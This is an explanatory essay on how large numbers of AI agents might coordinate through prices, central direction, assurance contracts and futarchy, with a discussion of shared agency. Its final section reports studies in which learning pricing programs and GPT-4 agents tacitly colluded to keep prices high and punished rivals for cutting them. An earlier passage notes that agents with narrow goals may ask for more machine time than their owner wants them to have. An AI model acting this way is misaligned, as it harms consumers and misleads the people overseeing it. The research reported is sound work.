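| 0 | −1.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.50 | −0.38 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |

Independent shocks mostly cancel out in the total, so the company gets about the amount it wanted. The price also shifts work from agents with high costs to agents with low costs, which equal quotas can't do. When all the shocks are the same, neither effect occurs, and a thousand agents behave like one large producer. Weitzman expected the correlation between shocks to be close to 1 among producers that use similar technology. Copies of one model running on one provider's machines nearly fit that description, although they may be working on very different jobs.

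The choice between prices and central direction matters less when agents can respond quickly. Weitzman noted that it wouldn't matter if planners could revise their instructions continuously and producers responded at once. An agent that hasn't started a job can respond at once, unlike a factory that has already hired staff and bought steel. A company could therefore correct a bad price within seconds, before the agent has wasted any work.

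A planner can also fix the total and let prices divide it, as the exchange in the outage example did with its 750 machines. Weitzman considered this better in theory than individual quotas when everyone produces the same thing. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of his analysis, shows that tradable quotas are never the most efficient of the three methods when the goods are complements. Trading can shift production from one good to the other when the planner needs both.

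### When nobody can wait

In Weitzman's model, the planner can wait for the producer to work out its best response. In an emergency, that response may take too long. *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay* (Bolton and Farrell, 1990) compares a central planner with producers who each decide whether to take on a job. Producers know their own costs, so the one with the lowest costs tends to come forward. But they don't know what the others will do, so they may all wait, or several may do the same work.

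*Bolton Farrell (1990)* (2010), a set of online notes, describes a two-producer version of the model. In terms of AI agents, suppose either of two agents could make a repair worth 10 dollars. Each agent's cost is equally likely to be 1 dollar or 5 dollars, and neither knows the other's cost. An agent that makes the repair alone earns 7.50 dollars. If both make it, they undercut each other and earn nothing.

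In each round, an agent can start or wait. A low-cost agent starts immediately, while a high-cost agent waits to see whether the other starts. If the other does not, the high-cost agent starts with a probability of one third in each later round.

| Costs | Probability | What happens | Value after costs (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap | 1/4 | Both make the repair in round one | 8 |
| One cheap, one expensive | 1/2 | The cheap agent makes the repair | 9 |
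| Both expensive | 1/4 | Both wait, then one or both make the repair | 4 on average if delay is harmless, 0 if the repair is useless after round one |

If delay is harmless, the average is 7.50 dollars. If the repair is useless after round one, the average is 6.50 dollars. A planner that knows nothing about the agents' costs and picks one at random averages 7 dollars in both cases, because it pays an average cost of 3 dollars and never waits. The planner therefore does better than prices only when the job is urgent.

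Private information also matters less when the two possible costs are almost equal, because the planner then loses very little by choosing without knowing them. Bolton and Farrell conclude that decentralisation is desirable when there is little urgency or a great deal of private information, but undesirable when a problem is urgent and private information matters less.

Raising the reward doesn't remove the problem. If an agent that made the repair alone earned 10 dollars instead of 7.50, two expensive agents would begin about half a round sooner on average, but the probability that both start at the same moment would rise from 20 to 33 percent.

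An auction could do better than either arrangement. The planner in this model can't ask the agents about their costs. If it could collect two accurate bids first, it would always choose the cheaper agent and get 8 dollars on average. People might need an hour for this, but AI agents could do it in seconds, so they could auction many jobs that are too urgent for a human auction. The bids still have to be accurate, and most of the models in *MarketBench* forecast their own success poorly.

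Bolton and Farrell found that the coordination problems disappear in the limit as the number of producers grows, provided everyone knows how costs are distributed. Suppose 1,000 agents have costs spread evenly between $0 and $10, and the reward for taking part falls steadily from $10 to zero as more of them join. Every agent can work out that those with costs below $5 should join. About 500 will join in the first round, typically give or take 16, without exchanging any messages. The result applies to jobs that grow with the population, but many emergencies need exactly one agent, however many are available.

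### Sending one ambulance

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's 1992 textbook *Economics, Organization and Management* uses the term "design attributes" for problems with two features: people know in advance roughly how the parts of a good solution fit together, and getting the fit wrong does more harm than other mistakes. Dispatching an ambulance is an example. Everybody knows that one ambulance should go to the patient. If the dispatcher sends the second nearest, the patient may wait another minute. But if crews choose for themselves after seeing what the trip pays, three might come, or none.

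Weitzman similarly considered a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. He preferred ordering each airline to supply some of the planes to naming a price for flights, because too few planes would mean disaster. He preferred this even though the orders would be inefficient, since the airlines' costs differ widely.

Suppose 1,000 AI agents notice that a payment server has failed, and exactly one of them should restart it. If they can't communicate and all follow the same rule, their best option is for each to restart it with a probability of one in a thousand. Then exactly one agent acts 37 percent of the time, none act 37 percent of the time, and two or more act 26 percent of the time. Posting a price for the restart wouldn't single out one agent. An auction would, but bidding takes time, and the job is so trivial that the winner would do it only slightly more cheaply than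 the others.

A numbered list of agents solves the problem better. Agent 1 restarts the server, and if it hasn't done so within a second, agent 2 does. This is central direction, because somebody has to write the list beforehand, but no dispatcher has to be running when the server fails.

However, Alonso (2008), in *When does coordination require centralization*, argues that decentralised decisions can be best even when coordination matters a great deal. Local managers know their own conditions best, although each is unsure what the others will decide. A head office can align their decisions, but it depends on their reports about local conditions, which managers who care mainly about their own division have a reason to slant. The ambulance case is easy because the dispatcher needs only the vehicles' positions, which it can get without relying on anyone's honesty.

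### Prices without payments

Copies of an AI agent that all pursue their owner's goal have less reason to slant their reports. Economists use "team" to mean a group whose members share a goal but know different things. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams to work out who should send what information to whom, and who should then decide. A team doesn't need payments to keep its members honest, but it may still use prices as a method of computation.

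Engineers call one such method dual decomposition. Suppose three copies share 12 machine-hours. A copy that gets x hours produces a value of ax − x²/2, where a is 10 for the first copy, 8 for the second and 6 for the third. The company wants the largest total value, but the limit of 12 hours ties the three choices together. Dual decomposition separates them by subtracting a charge p for every hour used beyond the limit:

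total value − p × (total hours − 12)

The company can rearrange this as a sum of separate terms, one per copy, plus a constant:

(value₁ − p × hours₁) + (value₂ − p × hours₂) + (value₃ − p × hours₃) + 12p

Once p is known, each copy can maximise its own term without knowing anything about the others. Its best choice is a − p hours. The coordinator then only has to find the p at which the three requests add up to 12, and it can use the price-update rule from Lange's tâtonnement. With a step of 0.25 it gets these results:

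| Round | Charge p | Hours requested by the three copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10, 8, 6 | 24 |
| 1 | 3 | 7, 5, 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 6.25, 4.25, 2.25 | 12.75 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 6.06, 4.06, 2.06 | 12.19 |

The charge approaches 4, and the copies end up with 6, 4 and 2 hours. The total value is 76, compared with 72 if each copy gets 4 hours. The charge is only a number that each copy uses in its own calculation, so no money changes hands and no copy needs a budget.

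The coordinator could have asked the copies for the values 10, 8 and 6 and solved the problem in one step. That would have been faster here, because prices save communication only when agents' preferences are more complicated. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* similarly concedes that if all costs are public and a planner can assign actions, its own pricing scheme becomes a form of distributed computation with no informational advantage.

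A single price can't produce some allocations. Suppose two copies each need either 8 hours or none, a finished job is worth 40 dollars to the company, and the company has 12 hours. At any price below 5 dollars an hour, both copies ask for 8 hours, for a total of 16. Above 5 dollars, neither asks for any, and at exactly 5 dollars, both are indifferent. The best allocation gives 8 hours to one copy, which a coordinator can do by picking either one.

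Agents in the same company don't necessarily share its goal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that developers can't be sure what a trained agent is optimising, and that they typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. An agent with that goal has a reason to ask for more machine time than the company wants it to have, even if its neighbour is an identical copy. Honest agents can also be wrong. If the first copy mistakenly believes that its *a* is 14, the charge settles at about 5.33 dollars, and the copy gets 8.67 hours instead of 6.

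### Can AI bring the knowledge to the centre?

Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that only the man on the spot had the relevant knowledge. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have argued that AI could make it possible to centralise much of this dispersed knowledge. An AI system could read every log and message in a company without first compressing them into statistics, as Hayek's central planner had to.

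AI agents seem especially well suited to central direction because much of what an agent knows about its current job is text that its owner can copy, whereas a shipper in 1945 knew things he had never written down. But reading all that text can take a lot of computation. If 1,000 agents each hold 100,000 tokens of notes and files, a central planner has to process 100 million tokens to learn what they know, and it has to start again when their work has moved on. If each agent submits one bid instead, the planner has to process 1,000 numbers.

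Brennan McDavid, Lynne Kiesling and David Chassin give a different reply in *Markets, agency, and trust* (March 2026). They argue that AI agents don't solve the knowledge problem but move it to the relationship between a person and their agent. Kiesling's summary on her blog, Knowledge Problem, describes a household whose agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heat pump overnight. The agent can compare thousands of prices, but it also has to know how much the family minds a cold bedroom, and the family may not know this until they wake up in one. People often discover what they want by seeing a result they dislike, so no record of the preference exists beforehand for a planner to use.

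That is a good reason to doubt that a central AI could look up what everyone wants, but a weaker reason to prefer markets, because the household's agent has the same gap in its knowledge whether it bids in a market or reports to a planner. The advantage of a market is probably that people can correct mistakes faster. A family can change one setting on its own agent, while a planner serving a million households has to learn about each complaint and work out which other households it applies to.

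McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin use local electricity markets as their test case. In their simulation platform, thermostats, batteries and water heaters bid according to their owners' preferences and adjust themselves when the market sets a price. They stress that such a system works only if people trust it enough not to watch it constantly. If owners keep checking and overriding their devices, the effort of supervision can cancel out the savings. This supervision is a new cost of using prices, in Coase's sense, that arises when people delegate their trading to software.

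The blog also cites Imas and Krishnan's simulations as vindicating Hayek. That claim is too strong, because prices never changed in the barter simulation.

### How large could a firm of AI agents grow?

If AI reduces the cost of giving orders by more than it reduces the cost of using markets, firms should grow. Hadfield and Koh argue that the limits on the size of human firms seem specific to humans. People can pass on only a small part of what they know, and slowly, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Employers have to monitor people because most dislike work, while developers could in principle design agents that don't shirk.

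Hadfield and Koh add reasons why a large firm might keep increasing its advantage over small ones. Its agents produce data as they work, and the firm can use the data to improve them and copy each improvement to every agent it runs. They also describe a model, by Chen, Elliott and Koh, in which falling organisational costs eventually make the economy switch suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

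Some of Coase's limits on the size of firms look weaker for AI. He thought large firms might have to pay more for staff because people like running their own small business, but this isn't a concern with copies of an agent. His point that managers may put resources to the wrong use is harder to dismiss. An orchestrator can know every agent's position and still misjudge which of two products customers will want next year. If all of its agents are copies of one model, they may share the misjudgement. Separate firms can make different bets, and those that bet badly lose their own money.

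Hadfield and Koh's chapter sets out questions for economists and doesn't measure how well AI firms coordinate. One is how a company could get its own agents to cooperate on tasks that nobody specified in advance. Human colleagues rely partly on favours and bonuses to do this, and Hadfield and Koh ask whether artificial agents will need record-keeping or some form of money. If they do, a company that had replaced the market with orders would have to bring back something like prices internally.

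## Can prices bring about a joint action?

Each archive agent that waited during the outage freed a machine, but the first few hundred agents to do their parts in a joint action may achieve nothing.

Suppose 1,000 agents search the same archive. Each could label its own files for 3 dollars of machine time. A search tool trained on the labels would save every agent 5 dollars, including agents that labelled nothing, but it would work only if at least 600 agents contributed labels.

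| Agents that label | Gain per labeller | Gain per other agent | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 599 | −3 | 0 | −1,797 |
| 600 | 2 | 5 | 3,200 |
| 1,000 | 2 | – | 2,000 |

Every agent is better off with 600 labellers than with none. But an agent that starts labelling alone loses 3 dollars, so having no labellers is an equilibrium, and the group can stay there indefinitely. Having exactly 600 labellers is also an equilibrium, because any labeller that stopped would lose its net gain of 2 dollars, and any of the other 400 agents that started would spend 3 dollars and gain nothing.

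### Why ordinary prices give no signal to start

When nobody labels, the missing 3,200 dollars doesn't show up in prices or as a shortage. Machine time costs what it usually does, every market clears, and labels have no price because nobody buys them.

Prices can even work against a joint action. If 300 agents began to label, their use of machine time would raise its price, which would discourage the 300 others still needed for the tool. A higher price helps in Hayek's tin example because users have to use less tin when somebody else needs more of it, but here agents have to label more when others do.

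A price could reflect what traders expect the group to do. Shares in a company that would profit from the tool would be expensive if traders expected 600 labellers and cheap if they expected none. But either expectation could come true, and the share price doesn't determine which one does.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational members of a large group won't act on their common interest unless somebody coerces them or offers a "selective incentive", a reward that only contributors get. David Hume had raised the same worry much earlier, in a passage quoted in Alexander Tabarrok's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow because each knows that the project ends if he drops out, but he called such an agreement among a thousand people "very difficult, and indeed impossible".

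Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguishes free riding, where people hold back because they expect others to succeed without them, from lack of assurance, where they hold back because they expect the others to fail. He imagines people who would never knowingly free ride but don't know this about one another. They still won't start, because none wants to waste effort on a project that will fail. Copies of an AI agent that all share their owner's goal could be in the same position.

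To isolate the lack of assurance, suppose that only agents that labelled may use the tool. Free riding is then impossible, and the agents face a coordination game with two equilibria: everybody labels, or nobody does. An agent should label if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that 599 or more others will, since 60 percent of the 5 dollar benefit equals the 3 dollar cost of labelling.

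If the tool is open to everyone, an agent's labels matter only when exactly 599 others label, and labelling is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 60 percent. If the other 999 agents decide independently, each with the same probability of labelling, the chance is at most 2.6 percent. Labelling then costs 3 dollars and brings an expected benefit of at most 13 cents. With ten agents and a threshold of six, the chance can be as high as 26 percent, which is still too low but shows why Hume thought the size of the group mattered.

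### Paying each participant

One solution is for a company to offer each agent $3.10 for its labels and stop buying once it has 600 sets. An agent that sells is at least 10 cents better off than if it had refused, whatever the others do. The payment is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, and it removes both free riding and lack of assurance.

The company spends 1,860 dollars. If it can keep non-payers out, it can sell each of the 1,000 agents access to the tool for 4 dollars, collect 4,000 dollars and still leave each agent better off. If it can't keep non-payers out, it will pay for the tool only if it wants it for its own reasons. A company that owned all 1,000 agents would pay, because it would collect the 5,000 dollars of savings.

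So prices can bring about a joint action, and the 600 labellers don't have to know what the labels are for. But the company chose the goal, worked out that 600 sets would be enough, and risked its own money. It also had to get the price right. At 2.90 dollars, a lone seller would lose 10 cents, and it would again be an equilibrium for nobody to label.

### Refunds for a failed attempt

An assurance contract requires much less outside money, because the participants bear the cost and the contract only protects them from acting alone. An organiser collects promises to label, which are binding only if at least 600 agents sign. In the version with money, each signer pays a deposit and gets it back if too few join, as on many crowdfunding sites.

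If only signers may use the tool, signing carries almost no risk. Suppose it costs an agent a tenth of a cent to read the contract. An agent that is certain nobody else will sign still won't sign, so nobody signing remains an equilibrium. But this equilibrium is fragile, because with a gain of 2 dollars, signing is worthwhile once the agent sees a 1 in 2,000 chance that enough others will sign, compared with the 60 percent chance it needed without a contract.

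If agents can use the tool without signing, free riding returns, because an agent that expects 600 others to sign gains 5 dollars by staying out and only 2 by signing. Tabarrok gives the example of a town that has to raise a dike to six feet before a flood. The mayor can stop free riding by announcing that work will start only if everyone agrees to help. Nobody can then leave the work to the others, but if one person refuses, the work doesn't start and the town floods. Tabarrok also points out that with 25 people this contract has more than 33 million equilibria, and the dike gets raised in only one of them.

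Unanimity becomes less likely as the group grows. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 99.9 percent chance of signing, all of them sign only 37 percent of the time. The organiser could instead invite only 600 agents and require all of them to sign. This would succeed 55 percent of the time, but the other 400 would get the tool for free.

### Adding a bonus to the refund

Tabarrok's own proposal, the dominant assurance contract, has an entrepreneur who pays people for having signed a contract that fails. It has three terms:

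- K is the number of signatures it needs.
- F is the bonus that each signer receives if fewer than K sign.
- S is what each signer pays if at least K sign, in which case the entrepreneur provides the good.

In the labelling example, K is 600, and S is the 3 dollars of machine time plus any fee the entrepreneur charges. If we ignore the fee for now and set the bonus at 10 cents, the outcome where nobody signs is no longer an equilibrium, because a lone signer collects 10 cents. An agent that expects the contract to fail now has a reason to sign it, so that expectation can't be self-fulfilling.

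If only signers may use the tool, signing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. A signer gets 2 dollars if the contract succeeds and 10 cents if it fails, while an agent that stays out gets nothing either way. All 1,000 should sign, so the contract would still succeed even if 400 agents were faulty, and the entrepreneur would never pay a bonus. Tabarrok compares this with a believable promise to repay every bank depositor, which can prevent a bank run and so never have to be kept.

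With an open tool, signing is dominant only if the entrepreneur needs every agent it invites. If it invites all 1,000 and needs 600, Tabarrok shows that exactly 600 sign in every equilibrium in which agents don't randomise. The tool gets built, but each agent would rather be one of the 400 that stay out. Identical agents with no way to settle who stays out may each sign with some probability. In a large group, an agent is then indifferent when the expected bonus from failure balances the 3 dollars it could save by staying out of a success, which gives

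chance of success ≈ F / (F + 3)

A bonus of 10 cents gives only a 3 or 4 percent chance of success. A bonus of 3 dollars raises the chance to about 50 percent, but each failure then costs the entrepreneur more than 1,700 dollars.

Tabarrok's article set randomising aside, but his later experimental work deals with it. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog where he writes, summarises an experiment he ran with Cason and Zubrickas. Owners of separate assets chose whether to sell to a project that needed several of them, and those who held out could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 percent, and projects reached their threshold nearly twice as often. That is a large improvement, but many projects could still have failed.

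Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) found in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* that paying the refund bonus only to early contributors worked as well as offering it to all contributors.

An entrepreneur also loses money by proposing something that agents don't want. Suppose the tool would save each agent only 2 dollars, less than the labelling costs. In equilibrium, 599 agents sign and no other agent adds the 600th signature, because it would then bear a cost greater than its saving. The entrepreneur owes the signers 59.90 dollars in total. The bonus therefore works as a small fine for bad proposals, provided that somebody holds the money in advance and can enforce the payment.

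### When nobody knows what the others want

The contract works best when the entrepreneur knows how much the good is worth to each agent. Tabarrok also analysed a case where agents' values are private and spread evenly between 0 and 1 dollar. The most profitable contract then requires about half the agents to sign, and it succeeds half the time. Otherwise the good isn't provided, even if it costs nothing to produce and every agent would like it.

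The entrepreneur doesn't earn much from it either. Tabarrok wrote that the expected profit in this example is proportional to the number of agents, but his formula implies that it grows only with the square root of that number. The profit depends on the chance that exactly the required number sign, which is the only case where every signer has to pay to get the good. That chance shrinks as the group grows. The expected profit is about 2 dollars with 100 agents and about 6.30 dollars with 1,000, although the good is worth 500 dollars in total to the larger group.

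*scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also doubts that these contracts can raise much money when it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. It suggests that artificial general intelligence might do better by predicting more accurately what agents want and by reading the code of agents that publish it. That seems plausible for copies of a known model. It would also mean that the entrepreneur learns what the agents want from a source other than prices.

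Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) presents the bonus as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson, who concluded in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system could set the level of such shared goods optimally. The article successfully challenges the view that only governments can provide these goods. It doesn't refute Samuelson's claim about optimality, because Tabarrok focuses on getting people to contribute and mostly leaves aside how to get them to reveal what the good is worth to them.

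### Is signing a collective decision?

| | Who proposes the goal | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The buyer | The buyer, who may recover the money from users |
| Assurance contract | The organiser | The signers, if enough sign |
| Dominant assurance contract | The entrepreneur | The signers if enough sign, the entrepreneur if not |

A company decides by itself to buy labels, and each agent decides only whether to sell them. This is not a collective decision, because no procedure combines the sellers' wishes.

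An assurance contract involves a collective decision, since it works much like a referendum that needs 600 yes votes. Unlike in most referendums, only the agents that vote yes have to pay if the motion passes, at 3 dollars each. If signers get a bonus when the contract fails, the result is harder to read as a vote, because some agents may sign only because they expect it to fail.

The contract replaces discussion with a count. This takes far fewer messages, but the agents can't amend the proposal, for example by suggesting that 500 sets of labels would be enough or that a different tool would be more useful.

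The agents also need a way to choose between rival proposals. If two entrepreneurs offer different tools that each need 600 labellers, and the agents split evenly between them, both contracts fail. Tabarrok concedes in a note that consumers need "some limited coordination" to choose the best provider. A large bonus might attract signatures to one contract, but that would favour the entrepreneur with the most money to risk, who may not have the best tool.

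### When a market price triggers the decision

The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government in which a market price determines whether the group acts. In the system that *Futarchy* describes, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on how a proposed policy would affect it. The policy becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise welfare.

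Traders make this estimate through bets that organisers cancel if a condition isn't met. For the 1,000 agents, the measure might be the average net gain per agent by the end of the month. One asset pays the average gain if the group adopts the labelling plan, and buyers get their money back if it doesn't. A second asset pays the average gain if the group rejects the plan, with refunds if it adopts it. If the first asset trades at $2.80 and the second at $0.10, traders expect the plan to add $2.70 per agent, and the rule requires the group to adopt it.

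The price provides the signal to start that ordinary prices lacked, but it works because the rule makes the result binding. If agents could ignore the result, announcing it might still be enough when only labellers can use the tool, because each agent would have good reason to expect the others to follow. If anyone can use the tool, each agent would still prefer to leave the work to others. Futarchy has to assign 600 agents and enforce the assignment. Those agents bear the burden of the labelling, while the traders' winnings come from other traders.

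Hanson cites evidence that betting markets forecast well, including markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. Forecasting a decision's effects is somewhat harder. If the group would adopt the plan only after good news about the archive, the first asset's price would reflect that news, and the plan would look better than it is.

Under futarchy, the group therefore still has to choose the measure and agree to obey the market, but it uses prices to settle the argument about consequences. Nobody has to persuade a majority that labels will help, because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it.

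### Do traders act together?

So far, a joint action has only required that enough agents do their parts. Philosophers usually require more before they say that people are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes John Searle's example of people in a park who run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe might make exactly the same movements in a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle thought the difference lay in their intentions.

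Searle also imagined business-school graduates who have read Adam Smith and set out to help humanity by each pursuing their own interests. Each intends to do their part and may believe that the others are doing theirs, yet the graduates do not seem to be acting collectively. Their situation closely resembles Hayek's price system.

*Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) gives a more precise account of what is missing. It describes two friends walking down Fifth Avenue with a stranger beside them. All three adjust their pace and avoid collisions. They may be in equilibrium, each doing the best they can given what the others do, and all three may know this, but only the friends are walking together.

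On Bratman's account, the friends share an intention because each intends that *they* walk, that both of their intentions help bring this about, and that their detailed plans fit together. These facts are common knowledge between them. They must also respond to each other along the way in ways that serve the shared goal, which *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* calls the mutual responsiveness condition. The archive agents in the outage met none of these conditions. Each intended to save money, and none had any intention about what the 1,000 agents would do with the machines.

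Agents that sign an assurance contract come closer to acting jointly. Each in effect declares that it will act if enough others do. This resembles the philosopher David Velleman's account of how one person can intend what several people will do, in which each intends the joint act on condition that the others intend it too. Critics replied that if everyone's intention depends on everyone else's, it is just as reasonable for all of them to do nothing. In an assurance contract, this corresponds to the equilibrium in which nobody signs. Tabarrok's bonus makes signing the better choice, but it does so by giving agents a reason to sign that has nothing to do with the shared goal.

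The signers can still fall short of Bratman's conditions. If one labeller's machine breaks down, the contract gives the others no reason to help, as long as 600 sets of labels arrive. But Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and he wrote them for small groups without a boss. Participants in a market that doesn't meet them might in principle share an intention in some other way.

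Margaret Gilbert thinks obligation is essential to acting together. In her view, people act together when they have a joint commitment, which they form by openly expressing their readiness to be committed with one another. Each then owes it to the others to do his part. If Jack and Sue are walking together and he races ahead, she is entitled to complain. Bratman thinks such obligations are common but not essential, and that they are usually ordinary moral obligations that come from promises or from letting others rely on you.

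Whether signers have a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense depends on whom they make their agreements with. The philosopher Thomas Smith (2015) notes in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity* that Gilbert thinks an agreement is enough to create a joint commitment. If each agent signs privately with the entrepreneur, there are 600 separate agreements, none of them between agents. A joint commitment seems much more likely if the agents pledge to one another in public. The number of agents isn't an obstacle, since Gilbert says in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that her account has no problem with larger cases.

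The two accounts also differ about quitting. Smith points out that any party can end a shared intention of Bratman's kind by dropping its own intention, while a joint commitment lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to end it. A binding contract is useful for a plan that needs 600 labellers because it keeps agents from leaving for better-paid jobs. An ordinary market binds agents only to individual sales.

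### Could a market be an agent?

Perhaps the market itself acts, even if the traders don't act together. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that companies, churches and governments can be agents. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out their three conditions, which they take to be necessary and jointly sufficient. An agent must have

- states that represent how things are, such as beliefs,
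- states that motivate it, such as desires,
- a capacity to process these states and act on them.

The conditions are functionalist, meaning that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of. Even a simple robot that finds fallen bottles and sets them upright meets the conditions.

A functionalist can make a good case for the market. The price of machine time rises when machines are scarce and causes agents to use less of it, which is roughly what a belief about scarcity would do. The traders' budgets and wants supply the motivation, and the exchange's rules turn both into an allocation. Trading also corrects some inconsistencies between prices. For example, one bet might pay a dollar if it rains and sell for 70 cents, while another pays a dollar if it doesn't and sells for 40 cents. A trader can then sell both for $1.10, pay out a dollar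 and keep 10 cents. These sales push the two prices back toward a total of one dollar.

A market is flexible, too. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a chain to save a drowning child. They act jointly but aren't a group agent, because the way they are organised doesn't determine what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. By contrast, a market in machine time would respond to a failed data centre, a rush of customers or a new type of chip without anyone making a fresh plan.

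The weak point is whether a market has a goal. With fixed budgets and many common kinds of preferences, a market behaves as if its single goal were a weighted combination of the traders' satisfaction, with more weight on those with larger budgets. But in Scarf's example, prices circle forever without the market getting closer to any goal. The labelling example is a problem even for well-behaved markets, because the prices stay where they are when 3,200 dollars is out of reach, while an agent whose goal was to benefit the traders would try something else.

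I think many economists would say the best functionalist reply is that entrepreneurs are part of the market. When a gain is unclaimed, somebody comes forward with an offer or a contract, so the system as a whole does try something else. This is a serious reply, and it means that the answer depends partly on where one draws the market's boundary. But entrepreneurs look for gains they can keep, which may be 6.30 dollars out of 500. The entrepreneur is also the one who notices the gain and forms a plan, so including entrepreneurs in the market doesn't obviously make the market itself an agent.

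On Pettit's recent account, members must also knowingly go along with what the group requires of them. Hayek's tin users don't meet this condition, since they needn't know that there is any pattern to contribute to. Pettit allows that ant colonies and beehives are agents of another sort, although their members follow more or less mechanical routines. He denies that people could form a group agent this way, because we treat what people do as their own responsible action. It is unclear whether AI agents are more like people or bees in this respect. A thousand simple bidding programs seem closer to a hive, so the functionalist may have a better case for them than for Hayek's traders.

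Even so, such a market couldn't make commitments the way a company can. Pettit argues that group agents can make and keep commitments because they have a voice, through a spokesperson or an agreed procedure. A customer who needs 600 sets of labels by Friday can hold a company to its promise, but in a market the customer has to find a particular trader who will promise to deliver them.

### Where the decision goes

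Agents don't need prices to start a joint action. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, describes a large concerted action that AI agents coordinated through a shared message board, with no reported role for prices. Talking lets agents propose goals to one another and change them.

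When a market replaces this deliberation, whoever writes the offer makes most of the decision. The buyer or entrepreneur picks the goal, the threshold and the deadline, and the agents can only accept or decline. In futarchy, whoever defines the measure of success has the same power. If the measure counts only the time saved in searching, traders will approve a tool that saves time even if it exposes everyone's private files.

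Agents who object to a joint action lose the most when an assurance contract replaces discussion. Suppose the search tool would harm 300 of the 1,000 agents by 20 dollars each, a total of 6,000 dollars, while the other 700 gain 5 dollars each as before. In a discussion, the 300 could explain the problem and might change some of the others' minds. An assurance contract only lets them decline to sign, and the other 700 are more than enough to bring it into force. The 300 could block it by paying 101 of the 700 slightly more than 2 dollars each not to sign, which would cost a little over 202 dollars and save them 6,000. But each of the 300 would prefer that the rest of the group paid, so they would first need an assurance contract of their own to raise the money.

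## Can markets make AI agents move together when nobody intends it?

The joint actions in the previous section all began with an offer that somebody wrote. Agents can also act alike without an offer. Sellers may all keep their prices high because each has learned that a price cut provokes its rivals, and traders may all sell at once because each reacts to the others' sales.

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. In the outage example, 1,000 agents rented 1,000 machines at 2 dollars before the data centre failed. A single owner of all the machines would have earned twice as much by charging 10 dollars and renting only 400 of them, to the customer-service agents. If separate sellers drifted to that price, an archive agent would see the same price as after a huge outage, and it would wait even though 600 machines were idle.

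### How sellers punish a price cut

When prices are high, every seller is tempted to undercut the others, so high prices last only if something deters undercutting. Suppose two sellers each earn 100 dollars a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it takes most of the customers and earns 150 dollars that day. But if the other then cuts its price too, and both earn only 70 dollars a day for the next five days, the first seller gains 50 dollars on the first day and loses 150 over the next five. A seller that expects this response will keep its price high.

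Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn such behaviour by trial and error. Two programs repeatedly set prices for similar products, and neither knew anything about the market at the start. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits with one entry for each price in each situation. The programs could choose among 15 prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, a program updated the entry for what it had just done:

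new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one result can move the estimate, and δ, set to 0.95, is the weight on later profits. The programs picked prices at random at first, then picked the price with the highest estimate more and more often.

The programs' profits were 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning settings. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and after five to seven periods both were usually back at their old prices. In more than 95 percent of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and their profits stayed close to the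 competitive level. This is good evidence that prices stayed high because of the threat of punishment, not because the programs had failed to learn how to compete.

The result seemed less alarming in practice because the programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day, but only about ten days at one price a second. Collusion also weakened as the number of sellers grew, from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

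### What language models write about price wars

Language models don't need the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or say that the competitor was a program. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and could leave notes for itself.

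The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One version told the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability. The other said that pricing below the competitor typically sells more. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but they were much higher under the first, where profits came close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without intending to fix prices.

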